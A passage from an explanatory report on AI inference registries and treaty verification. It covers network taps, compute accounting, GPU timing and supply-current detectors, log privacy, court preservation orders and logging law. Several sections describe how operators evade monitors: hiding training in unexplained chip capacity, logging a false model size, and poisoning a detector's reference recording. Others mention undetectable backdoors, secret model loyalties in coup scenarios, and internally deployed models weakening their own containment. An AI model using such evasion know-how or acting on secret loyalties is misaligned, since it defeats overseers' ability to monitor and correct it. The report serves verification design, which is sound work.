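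The rule also applies only to machines that run this software. An operator with a copy of the model could load it onto a server without the software.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Inspectors could instead watch the connections between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes placing a gateway device just inside the point where the encryption of outside traffic ends. Every link to the AI chips has to pass through such a device, including those from the company's own offices. An employee who prompts the model from another building therefore leaves a trace, even without a receipt.

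The inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic. Suppose each hash covers 150 messages and each message contains one token of an answer. The model gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspectors challenge that hash, the operator has to send both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which reruns them, rebuilds the 150 messages and compares their hash with the one the inspectors received.

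With an inference registry, the operator would also have to point to the entries for those two answers. If inspectors found traffic that no entry accounted for, they would know an entry was missing. They can choose which hashes to challenge long after the traffic has passed, so the operator can't prepare only the convenient records. This doesn't settle what the inspectors may learn from the readable data.

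Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same computer chip, so under this design each side relies on its own processors and checks the other's. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it, give the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

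The storage estimate assumes 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token were a separate message with its own hash, the inspectors would store about 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of readable data. Hard drives for the operator's data would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately high. Using one hash for every 100 messages would cut the inspectors' share to 2 petabytes a year.

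Grouping also protects customers. The tap adds no secret random number before hashing, so an inspector could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. The paper calculates that in the worst case, one specialised chip could work out any sensible phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message.

Nobody has yet built the full device, although the paper expects a demonstration to need only a small team of engineers for a few months. The method also has limits that a working device wouldn't remove:

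- Inspectors have to monitor the site physically, because the hashes are worth little if the operator can run another cable out of the building.
- The taps catch results on their way out and do not directly detect hidden work. An operator could train a model, or have agents do research, and keep the results inside.
- Some information could still leave unnoticed in ordinary-looking traffic, mainly in the model's own answers, because reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences.

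More taps between chips inside the data centre would help detect unlogged work that stays there. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

### Adding up the chips' work

Compute accounting, which compares the logged work with the chips' full capacity, can look for hidden work without waiting for a result to leave.

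Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Its registry lists 10^12 tokens a day, including prompt tokens, processed by a model that uses 70 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations.

Logged work: 10^12 × 1.4 × 10^11 = 1.4 × 10^23 operations a day

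Peak capacity: 10,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^23 operations a day

The log entries account for about 16% of the chips' peak capacity. The other 84% may have gone unused, because some chips may be idle at night and busy chips never reach their peak speed, since they spend time waiting for data from memory. Baker and colleagues report that the share of peak speed a chip achieves, called its utilisation, ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

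They suggest counting chip-hours instead:

chip-hours explained = logged operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The estimate of unlogged inference depends heavily on the utilisation that the inspectors assume.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Share of the day's total |
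|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 240,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 194,000 | 81% |
| 40% | 97,000 | 41% |
| 60% | 65,000 | 27% |

If the operator achieves 40% and uses the remaining chip-hours for hidden training at the same rate, it gets about 2 × 10^23 operations a day, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about seven weeks. If the operator achieves only 16.2%, there is no hidden run. The log is the same in both cases.

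Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors assume a high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain secret capacity by being more efficient than it admits. This assumption makes an honest but inefficient operator look as if it is hiding capacity. They suggest that inspectors could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Rivals may find this hard to arrange because it means sharing technology.

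The sum also depends on the entries being true. An operator could answer every prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model but log a 70-billion-parameter one. Answering the prompts would then take a tenth of the logged operations, and the operator could use the other nine tenths of the logged capacity for something else. So the inspectors still have to rerun a sample of entries or ask for proofs.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. This works better for inference than for training, because inference normally involves no repeated operations. But the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chip moves and the weather. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

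An operator could also exploit differences between machines. Say that for the same electricity, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could report 100 units of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, while actually doing 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors reject any report in which jobs were not assigned to servers reasonably efficiently.

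### Testing whether idle chips are really idle

Inspectors can also test the unexplained capacity directly. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a chip small computing tasks and time the replies. One task is a puzzle that the chip can solve only by trying many inputs. If one input in 10^10 works, an idle chip that tries 10^9 a second needs 10 seconds on average, and the same chip needs 20 if it gives half its capacity to another job.

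Because of luck, the time for a single puzzle typically varies by as much as the average itself, so the inspector has to average over many puzzles. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of puzzles, so 100 of them give an estimate to within about 10%.

An operator could pause a hidden job whenever a puzzle arrived. To prevent this, the inspector could keep supposedly idle chips busy with puzzles, which would use up the capacity a hidden job needs. This takes considerable power, although puzzles built from matrix multiplications, which AI chips are designed to do, take less.

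Inspectors could also check a chip's memory. A chip can read its own memory much faster than data stored elsewhere, so Monfared and colleagues have it hash data that should be there and time the response. An inspector could fill the supposedly free memory with random data and then request hashes of parts of it. Quick, correct replies would suggest that there was no room for an undeclared model. The tests don't rely on trusted hardware, but Monfared and colleagues describe them as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

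### What the supply current reveals

Different jobs also draw electricity in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. For part of that time the chip did declared work, which meant reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. Kimpson trained a detector on this part alone, so it needed no examples of cheating. The detector flags any five-second window that looks unlike the declared work.

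The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, the system raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, did much worse against some disguises they had not seen, and one caught only 43%.

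The weak point is the reference recording. The inspector makes it on the operator's chip, and the operator might run some training during the recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. Detection of one kind of disguised training fell to zero, and the monitor raised no alarm on declared work. Testing the monitor on ordinary training didn't expose the problem, because it still flagged more than 99.66% of that training. An honest mistake is often easier to spot. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

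The results come from a single chip and a very small model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool this detector. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce about 27,000 a day across 10,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once and start with mild responses. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating, and only later demanding a pause or imposing a penalty.

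For an inference registry, the method's larger limitation is that it detects training. It can't distinguish unlogged answers from logged ones because both draw current in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a network restriction that also targets training. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to each other and only slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training, so hidden inference would still be possible.

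Unlogged inference could be detected only from the total compute used, which is never known exactly. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the chip-hours in the example above. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 100 chips. At 40% utilisation, these would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so inspectors looking for a large training run could safely ignore them. But the same 100 chips could generate about 25 billion unlogged tokens a day, or some 50 million answers of 500 tokens. Compute accounting could therefore become good enough to rule out a large secret training run long before it could show that an inference registry is complete.

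### Data centres that nobody declared

All of these checks assume that inspectors know where the chips are. A government could keep a perfect registry at its declared data centres and run unlogged inference at a secret one. This is a serious objection to any registry meant for a treaty, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats secret data centres as out of scope.

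*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors track chips rather than search for hidden data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory. Countries would report the chips they already have and let inspectors count them, and security cameras could then show that none had left. Export controls that keep chips in fewer countries would reduce the number of governments that have to take part.

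Chips could also help show where they are. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delay of each reply would put an upper limit on its distance from that server. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. That processor could check the chip's location and require a software update about every three months. A chip that missed an update would stop working, so a secret data centre would soon be useless. The design would have to resist tampering by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

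Sealed cases would not help with ordinary chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. They think inspectors could trace many existing chips after the fact, but acknowledge that this would be difficult.

They answer the objection mainly by arguing that inspectors shouldn't depend on any one method. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle find both hidden work and hidden data centres.

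| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign a record of each job and refuse work that breaks the rules | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the declared work needs | Imprecise, and the method has unsolved technical problems |
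| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden work or hidden sites that staff know about | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Signs of either, without the other country's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors can't find a building by themselves, so Baker and colleagues pair them with chip tracking and tamper-proof servers that reject prohibited work.

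The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Someone might hide one from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees could reveal it.

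A government might watch its own staff closely enough to stop them from reporting anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could require relevant employees to regularly visit an office run by the inspectors. All of them would go, so a visit wouldn't identify a whistleblower. The method will probably become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a data centre is doing.

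These replies are fairly convincing for large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and hiding an operation of that size from all six layers would be hard. But a few servers can run a trained model, and only a few people might be needed to maintain them. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors or human sources could reliably catch such small uses.

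Controlling where the model's weights can go may be a better way to prevent small-scale unlogged inference. If the weights stay encrypted and only monitored chips have the key, nobody can run the model anywhere else, and inspectors need to watch only those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach as promising, with security strong enough to keep the weights inside one closely watched data centre. The approach can't work for a model whose weights are already public, because anyone with suitable chips can download them and run the model without logging the inference.

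## Can auditors learn what a model was used for without exposing users' data?

The log's entries contain hashes in place of the text, so an auditor who has every entry and a proof for each one may still not know whether a model was used to answer mortgage questions or plan cyberattacks. Logging the text would solve this, but it would expose customers' finances and companies' trade secrets to everyone who read the log.

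An auditor can enforce some rules, such as a list of approved models, from the fingerprints alone. But to enforce a ban on certain uses, like weapons design, a person or a program has to read the conversation and judge whether it breaks the ban.

### What a complete proof leaves open

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives two reasons not to trust an answer just because a ledger entry lists it next to a model and a prompt. The entry alone doesn't prove that the model produced that answer from that prompt. Even with such a proof, a hash of the weights identifies the model without showing that it behaves as users expect.

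Proofs of inference can answer the first objection. A *Sable* proof costs only a few cents, even though the survey describes cryptographic proofs as requiring a lot of computation. An operator whose model has public weights could therefore afford a proof for any disputed answer.

The second objection is harder to answer. According to the survey, knowing the exact training data isn't enough to predict how a model will behave, because its behaviour also depends on the training procedure and the computing environment. No one has a generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training, by examining the weights. A registry can link a fingerprint to a laboratory's safety tests, but those tests cover only the situations the laboratory thought to try.

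A proof doesn't show that the answer is right, either. The mortgage customer asked for a loan of 6.25 times their income. The bank can prove that its well-tested model answered yes, but whether the customer can afford the loan depends on interest rates, debts and living costs.

Auditors also can't always tell a user's purpose from the registry. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same model the same question about a dangerous dose and get the same answer. Their entries might differ only in their times and random numbers.

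| Question about an entry | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed it? | The Merkle tree and the witnesses |
| Did this model produce this answer from this prompt? | A complete proof, a suitable hardware quote or an exact rerun |
| Does the model generally behave well? | Tests of the model with that fingerprint, but only in part |
| Is the answer correct? | Facts from outside the log |
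| What did the user want it for? | The text, the user's other requests and their circumstances |

An operator could label each entry with a purpose, such as "customer service", but the log would preserve the label even if it was false. The survey describes the same problem with blockchain records of whether a picture came from an AI. If the program that classified the picture was wrong, the ledger keeps the error permanently.

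A signed label can still help hold the operator accountable. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), an Internet-Draft about public registers of AI systems, has operators commit in advance to the purposes for which they may use each kind of data. This doesn't restrict what the system does, but if an auditor later finds a different use, the operator can't pretend to have declared that use from the start.

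### Guessing a yes-or-no answer

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant receives the prompt "Does this biopsy show cancer? Answer yes or no", and the clinic logs a plain SHA-256 hash of the answer. An outsider can learn the diagnosis by hashing "Yes" and "No" and comparing the results with the log entry.

Longer text is no safer if it follows a pattern. If the clinic always asks whether a named patient has a named condition, 10 million names and 1,000 conditions make 10^10 possible prompts. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could hash them all in 10 seconds.

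The remedy is the long random number that the bank added to its text in the first example, which cryptographers call a salt. Reilly uses this formula for each field of a record:

commitment = HASH(field name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value)

The salt has at least 128 random bits. To test whether the answer was "Yes", an outsider would have to try up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) salts. A billion computers, each trying a billion salts a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

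Every field needs its own salt. If the clinic used one salt throughout, all its "Yes" answers would have the same commitment, and anyone who learned the salt to check one answer could guess the rest. Including the field's name stops the clinic from presenting a commitment to one field as a commitment to another.

The salt also has to stay secret. Websites often store salts next to their customers' hashed passwords, which works reasonably well because a good password is hard to guess. But when there are only two possible answers, anyone who has the salt can hash both and see which one matches the log. A thief who copied the clinic's salts could work out the diagnoses from the public log, and the clinic couldn't withdraw the entries.

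The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) say that hashes without a salt or secret key generally don't protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain. Even a salted hash counts as personal data, so the clinic would have to follow privacy law for the entries as well as the text behind them.

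Reilly's draft is stricter. It bars prompts, answers and people's identities from the register, even as commitments, because anyone who holds the salt can use a commitment to confirm a guess. This rule works for the draft because it covers AI systems and events such as incidents, not individual runs. An inference registry that adopted the rule could not be used to settle what an assistant told a customer.

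### What the entries reveal without any text

A receptionist who remembers who was in the consulting room at 14:07 knows which patient a log entry from that time is about. The number of entries reveals how busy the clinic is. In Reilly's example, a burst of records about suspended systems would reveal an incident before the operator had announced it.

Identifiers reveal more. The EDPB treats even a random-looking identifier, such as a user's public key, as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. If all of a patient's entries had the same account number, the receptionist could use the 14:07 entry to find the time of every other consultation. Giving each conversation a new random identifier would prevent this.

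Reilly recommends publishing entries in batches on a fixed schedule and giving them all the same set of fields. An inference registry could also put the exact time in a separate commitment, which the operator would open for an investigator. Hiding the volume is harder. Dummy entries would hide it, but a treaty inspector couldn't add up the logged work unless the operator could prove which entries were dummies.

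### Deleting the content and keeping the log

European law gives people a right to have an organisation erase their data in many circumstances. Entries can't be removed from an append-only log, so the bank has to plan for deletion before it writes an entry. It can keep the text and the salt in an ordinary database and put only the commitment in the log. When the customer asks for deletion, the bank destroys the text and the salt.

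The EDPB compares three ways of doing this:

| What the log holds | What the operator destroys | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted text | The key | Someone may have copied the key, or may break the encryption years later |
| A salted or keyed hash | The text and the salt or key | Someone may have copied the salt or key, or may break the hash function |
| A perfectly hiding commitment | The text and the random number | Someone may have copied the text and the number |

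A perfectly hiding commitment gives no information about the text, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The Pedersen commitment is a standard example:

commitment = g^v × h^r (mod p)

Here v is the answer written as a number, r is a secret random number, and g, h and p are public. For any other answer v′, some number r′ gives exactly the same commitment. Once the bank has destroyed v and r, no one can tell from the commitment whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". With a 256-bit hash and a 128-bit salt, by contrast, only one of the two answers is likely to fit, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the right one.

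This protection weakens the guarantee that matters in a dispute, because a large quantum computer could calculate a false r′ that would let the bank open its "Yes" as a "No". No commitment can make both secrecy and evidence unbreakable, so a registry's designers have to choose which should withstand future computers.

The EDPB says in its guidance that organisations can't excuse a failure to erase data by saying that erasure is technically impossible, and it recommends other tools if they don't need a blockchain's strong integrity. It advises against recording personal data on a blockchain as plain, encrypted or hashed text, because deletion requests are then hard to meet. That leaves commitments as the best fit for an inference registry. Parts of the guidance don't apply to a ledger that one organisation controls for its own use, but it's unclear whether a bank's own log with outside witnesses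 would count as such a ledger.

Deletion also destroys evidence. The bank can no longer show what its assistant said, although the customer still can if they kept a copy of the text and the salt. Otherwise, the commitment only keeps the tree intact for the other entries.

A dishonest bank might destroy an embarrassing conversation and claim that the customer had requested the deletion. Reilly therefore requires the operator to add an Erasure Record to the log. The record lists the entry, the fields, the time and the legal basis, but not who made the request. In the draft's example, the operator registers a system in entry 4127, reports an incident in entry 5102, and records in entry 5140 that it has erased one field of entry 4127. An auditor in 2034 could still confirm that the field had existed and that the operator erased it after the incident. With an inference registry, an auditor could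 also check whether erasures cluster during investigations.

Reilly admits three limits:

- Anyone who received the text before the erasure still has it.
- Values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, may remain guessable. This seems to be a danger only if someone kept the salt, since the draft says elsewhere that an attacker without it can't try out values at all.
- It isn't settled in any jurisdiction the author knows of whether destroying the salt satisfies a legal duty to erase.

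The third limit is less serious in Europe because of guidance the EDPB published a month before the draft appeared. The EDPB accepts there that a perfectly hiding commitment is useless to anyone once the data behind it is gone. But the draft uses salted hashes, which the EDPB treats more cautiously, and the guidance does not bind courts.

### When a court forbids deletion

Destroying a salt works only if the operator is allowed to destroy it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports. The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery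 deal with news outlets* (2025).

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that a court order to keep them covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business customers who reach the models through their own software. The order didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that the court refused to reconsider because it was too early, in its view, to weigh whether the order was proportionate.

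On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. MLex reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts. Later that month, OpenAI said it was storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. It is unconfirmed whether the company has since deleted that data.

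The news outlets also demanded conversations from before the preservation order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand over anonymised copies, finding that Judge Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the documents' relevance. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

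An inference registry would not have avoided this conflict, because the court needed the text, but it could have made the sample more credible. With a commitment for each conversation, both sides could have used a public random number to select the 20 million conversations, and the news outlets could have checked that nobody had altered them.

Only the customers with nothing in storage were beyond the reach of any preservation order. A registry could offer the same protection by leaving the text and the salt only with the user. Investigators would then depend on users to come forward, which a wronged mortgage customer would do but a user planning a crime would not.

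### Opening records in a sealed room

A court can punish a party that leaks the data it receives. Rival governments have no such court over them, so they would need technical protection. One proposal is a secure auditing environment, a group of isolated computers inside the operator's own site. Its job is to open a few of the records behind the inspectors' hashes, which could come from network taps or a registry. An audit would work like this:

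1. The inspectors pick hashes at random and send their choice in through a link that physically carries data in one direction only.
2. The operator loads the matching records, and the computers check them against the hashes.
3. Software that both sides have approved reruns the inferences and looks for breaches of the agreed rules.
4. A verdict leaves the site in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as "pass" or "fail".

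As with the taps, each side relies on its own machines and checks the other's. The operator also passes the outgoing signal through its own equipment, so the inspectors' machines can't hide data in the timing or the colour of the light.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that neither side can fully inspect, so a small, simple device would control each chip. The device would give the chip the prompt and settings but withhold the recorded answer, then compare the chip's output with that answer. Because a tampered chip would never receive the recorded answer, it couldn't fake a match.

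If the inspectors open 3,000 records a day and get one bit for each, at most 375 bytes of verdicts leave the site daily. Even so few bits could be damaging if the inspectors could choose any question, such as whether a record mentions a particular weapon, so the operator has to approve the software. A deliberate fault can also leak a bit, so the two sides would need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

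A registry would make these audits more precise because an entry can correspond to exactly one conversation, whereas a tap's hash may begin or end in the middle of one. Inspectors could also recheck old records with better software, so anyone cheating would have to evade detection by programs that don't exist yet. But rechecking works only if the operator keeps the text for years, and privacy law may require deleting it much sooner.

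The environment is still a proposal, and its designers would have to work out how to tell a technical fault from an attempt to cheat. Random sampling also works much better for some rules than for others. It can show that a forbidden use makes up less than 0.1% of all requests. But if someone used 20 of the day's 17 billion requests to plan an attack, the chance that 3,000 random samples would include at least one of them is about 1 in 280,000.

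### How well can software judge purpose?

To find rare misuse, software would have to read every conversation, inside the sealed environment or on the operator's systems. Most of its alarms would probably be false. Suppose one request in 10,000 is misuse, and the software catches 95% of misuse while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent requests. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. At 17 billion requests a day, it would raise about 170 million false alarms daily.

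A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 set-ups of monitoring software. The better ones were good at telling misuse from ordinary work overall, but none located the harm well when a user had split up the task.

A verdict on a single registry entry can therefore be correct and still miss the user's purpose. The software needs the user's other requests, but giving each conversation a new identifier, which protects the clinic's patients, also hides which requests came from the same user. A compromise would be to record a commitment to a lasting user identifier and open it only inside the auditing environment. Auditors could then sample users instead of requests, and the software could read everything a sampled user had asked. It would still miss a task that someone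 spread over several accounts or several companies' models.

Software of this quality is good enough to choose which conversations people should review, but not to penalise anyone automatically. Reviewers will have to read some innocent users' conversations.

### Logging a company's own use

An AI company's own staff are the first users of its most capable model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use new models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call internal deployment a key source of both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

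*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. Companies use unreleased models to write security code and to interpret safety tests, so a model that misbehaved could weaken the systems meant to contain it. The post compares the risk to that of a biology laboratory, where a containment failure can harm people outside. It argues that companies will soon also need controls that can stop a dangerous action as it happens.

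*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, focuses more on the people in charge. It describes how a chief executive could have AI systems build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, which might eventually run military equipment. Model refusals may not prevent this, because some steps towards a coup look like lobbying or ordinary security work, and a pattern may appear only over many sessions. The report therefore recommends logging internal use and reviewing it alongside each user's role and duties. It also recommends telling trusted outsiders who uses the systems, for what, and with how much computing power.

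These reviews would need the information that Reilly keeps out of a register. The draft bans records of which employee used which system, because an inventory of AI systems could easily become a tool for watching staff. Both concerns are reasonable. A company could record the employee's role and a commitment to their name in the entry, and open the commitment only when reviewers had found a suspicious pattern.

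Forethought acknowledges that overly cautious rules could have serious drawbacks, and that many security measures reduce productivity or create legal risk. The New York Times case shows one such risk, which is that a court can order a company to hand over logs it has kept. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* acknowledges that some companies may be reluctant to monitor everything, and suggests that they could take partial steps in the meantime.

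Forethought's most serious concession is that a leader who wanted to seize power could remove many of the safeguards first. It replies that some people will try only if an easy opportunity arises, and that safeguards are harder to remove when other powerful parties rely on them. A registry with outside witnesses would help because a chief executive could order staff to stop logging but couldn't delete existing entries, and anyone who followed the checkpoints would see the number of new entries fall.

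## Who would keep the registry, and does any law require one?

In most cases, a company could probably stop logging AI inference without breaking the law. The closest legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

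### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires companies to build high-risk systems so that they can automatically record events throughout their life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after it has supplied the system, or to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider largely decides which events those are.

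The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They don't have to include a model fingerprint.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

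If the bank kept its logs for only six months, it could delete them just before the mortgage customer complained. A mortgage lasts for decades, so a regulator could reasonably argue that a suitable period is much longer.

The bank's assistant may not be high-risk. The Act's list covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains products probably isn't covered, but one that tells customers what they can afford may be. The provider makes this judgement first. Reilly warns readers of AI registers that an entry records how the operator classified its system, and that this classification may be wrong.

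| Feature of an inference registry | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|
| An entry for every run | Only for remote biometric identification, which needs the times of each use |
| A fingerprint of the model | No |
| Retention | Yes, normally for at least six months |
| Tamper evidence | Not in the logging articles |
| An independent keeper | No; providers and deployers keep the logs they control |
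| Publication | No, but authorities can demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request |

An ordinary database could satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act if it recorded the right events. The article doesn't require an append-only ledger, though some sellers of compliance software claim it does. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter how a system works, which is a good reason to secure the logs, but it isn't aimed at a provider that edits its own logs.

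Ojewale and colleagues reasonably describe their tamper-evident audit trails as aligned with Article 12, though their summary of the article is too generous. They write that the required logs let regulators verify whether a system operated as it should, but regulators can't do that with a log the provider can secretly edit.

The Act does give companies a reason to keep logs honestly. A company that fails to keep them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and one that gives authorities incorrect information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. But an authority would first have to notice that someone had changed the log, which witnesses would make much easier.

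### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The timetable was changed in 2026, and these dates probably now apply, but it is unconfirmed whether the final amendment kept them.

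Either way, the duties did not cover the bank's March 2026 conversation. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules apply to systems already in service on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The Act has separate rules for systems that public authorities use.

ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems, could fill in the details. By 2025, it had reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote. Its stated scope covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Publication of the final version is unconfirmed. Following such a standard is voluntary, but if the Commission formally recognised it under the Act, companies that followed it would be presumed to meet the Act's requirements that it covers.

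### The United States and China

No general US federal law appears to require a record of each AI inference. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to log inferences.

Older rules for particular industries may go further than the AI Act. US brokers must keep their business communications, usually for at least three years, which presumably include messages an AI assistant writes to clients. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate an altered or deleted record. The AI Act's logging articles contain no similar protection against tampering.

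China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. China's rules on synthetic content also require providers to keep logs. Since September 2025, a service that gives a user AI-generated content without a visible label has had to record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. None of these rules appears to require an append-only ledger or a third party to keep the records.

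### Four possible keepers

Since the law leaves the choice open, the keeper could be the operator, an industry body, a regulator or an open network.

| Keeper | Who can write | Who can read | Who can halt the log | Who pays | If an entry exposes its author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with outside witnesses | The operator | Witnesses see the roots; others see what the operator or a court opens | The operator, or enough witnesses by refusing to sign | The operator | The operator can't remove the entry unnoticed, but it can withhold the text |
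| Industry body | Member companies | Auditors, under rules that the members set | The body's board | Members, through fees | The body must act against a company that funds it |
| Regulator | Companies that the law covers | Officials and courts | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The regulator can fine the author, unless the author is another part of the government |
| Open network | Anyone who pays the fee | Anyone | A large enough group of node owners | Operators through fees, or token holders through newly issued tokens | The entry stays public, but an author using a false name may lose only its deposit |

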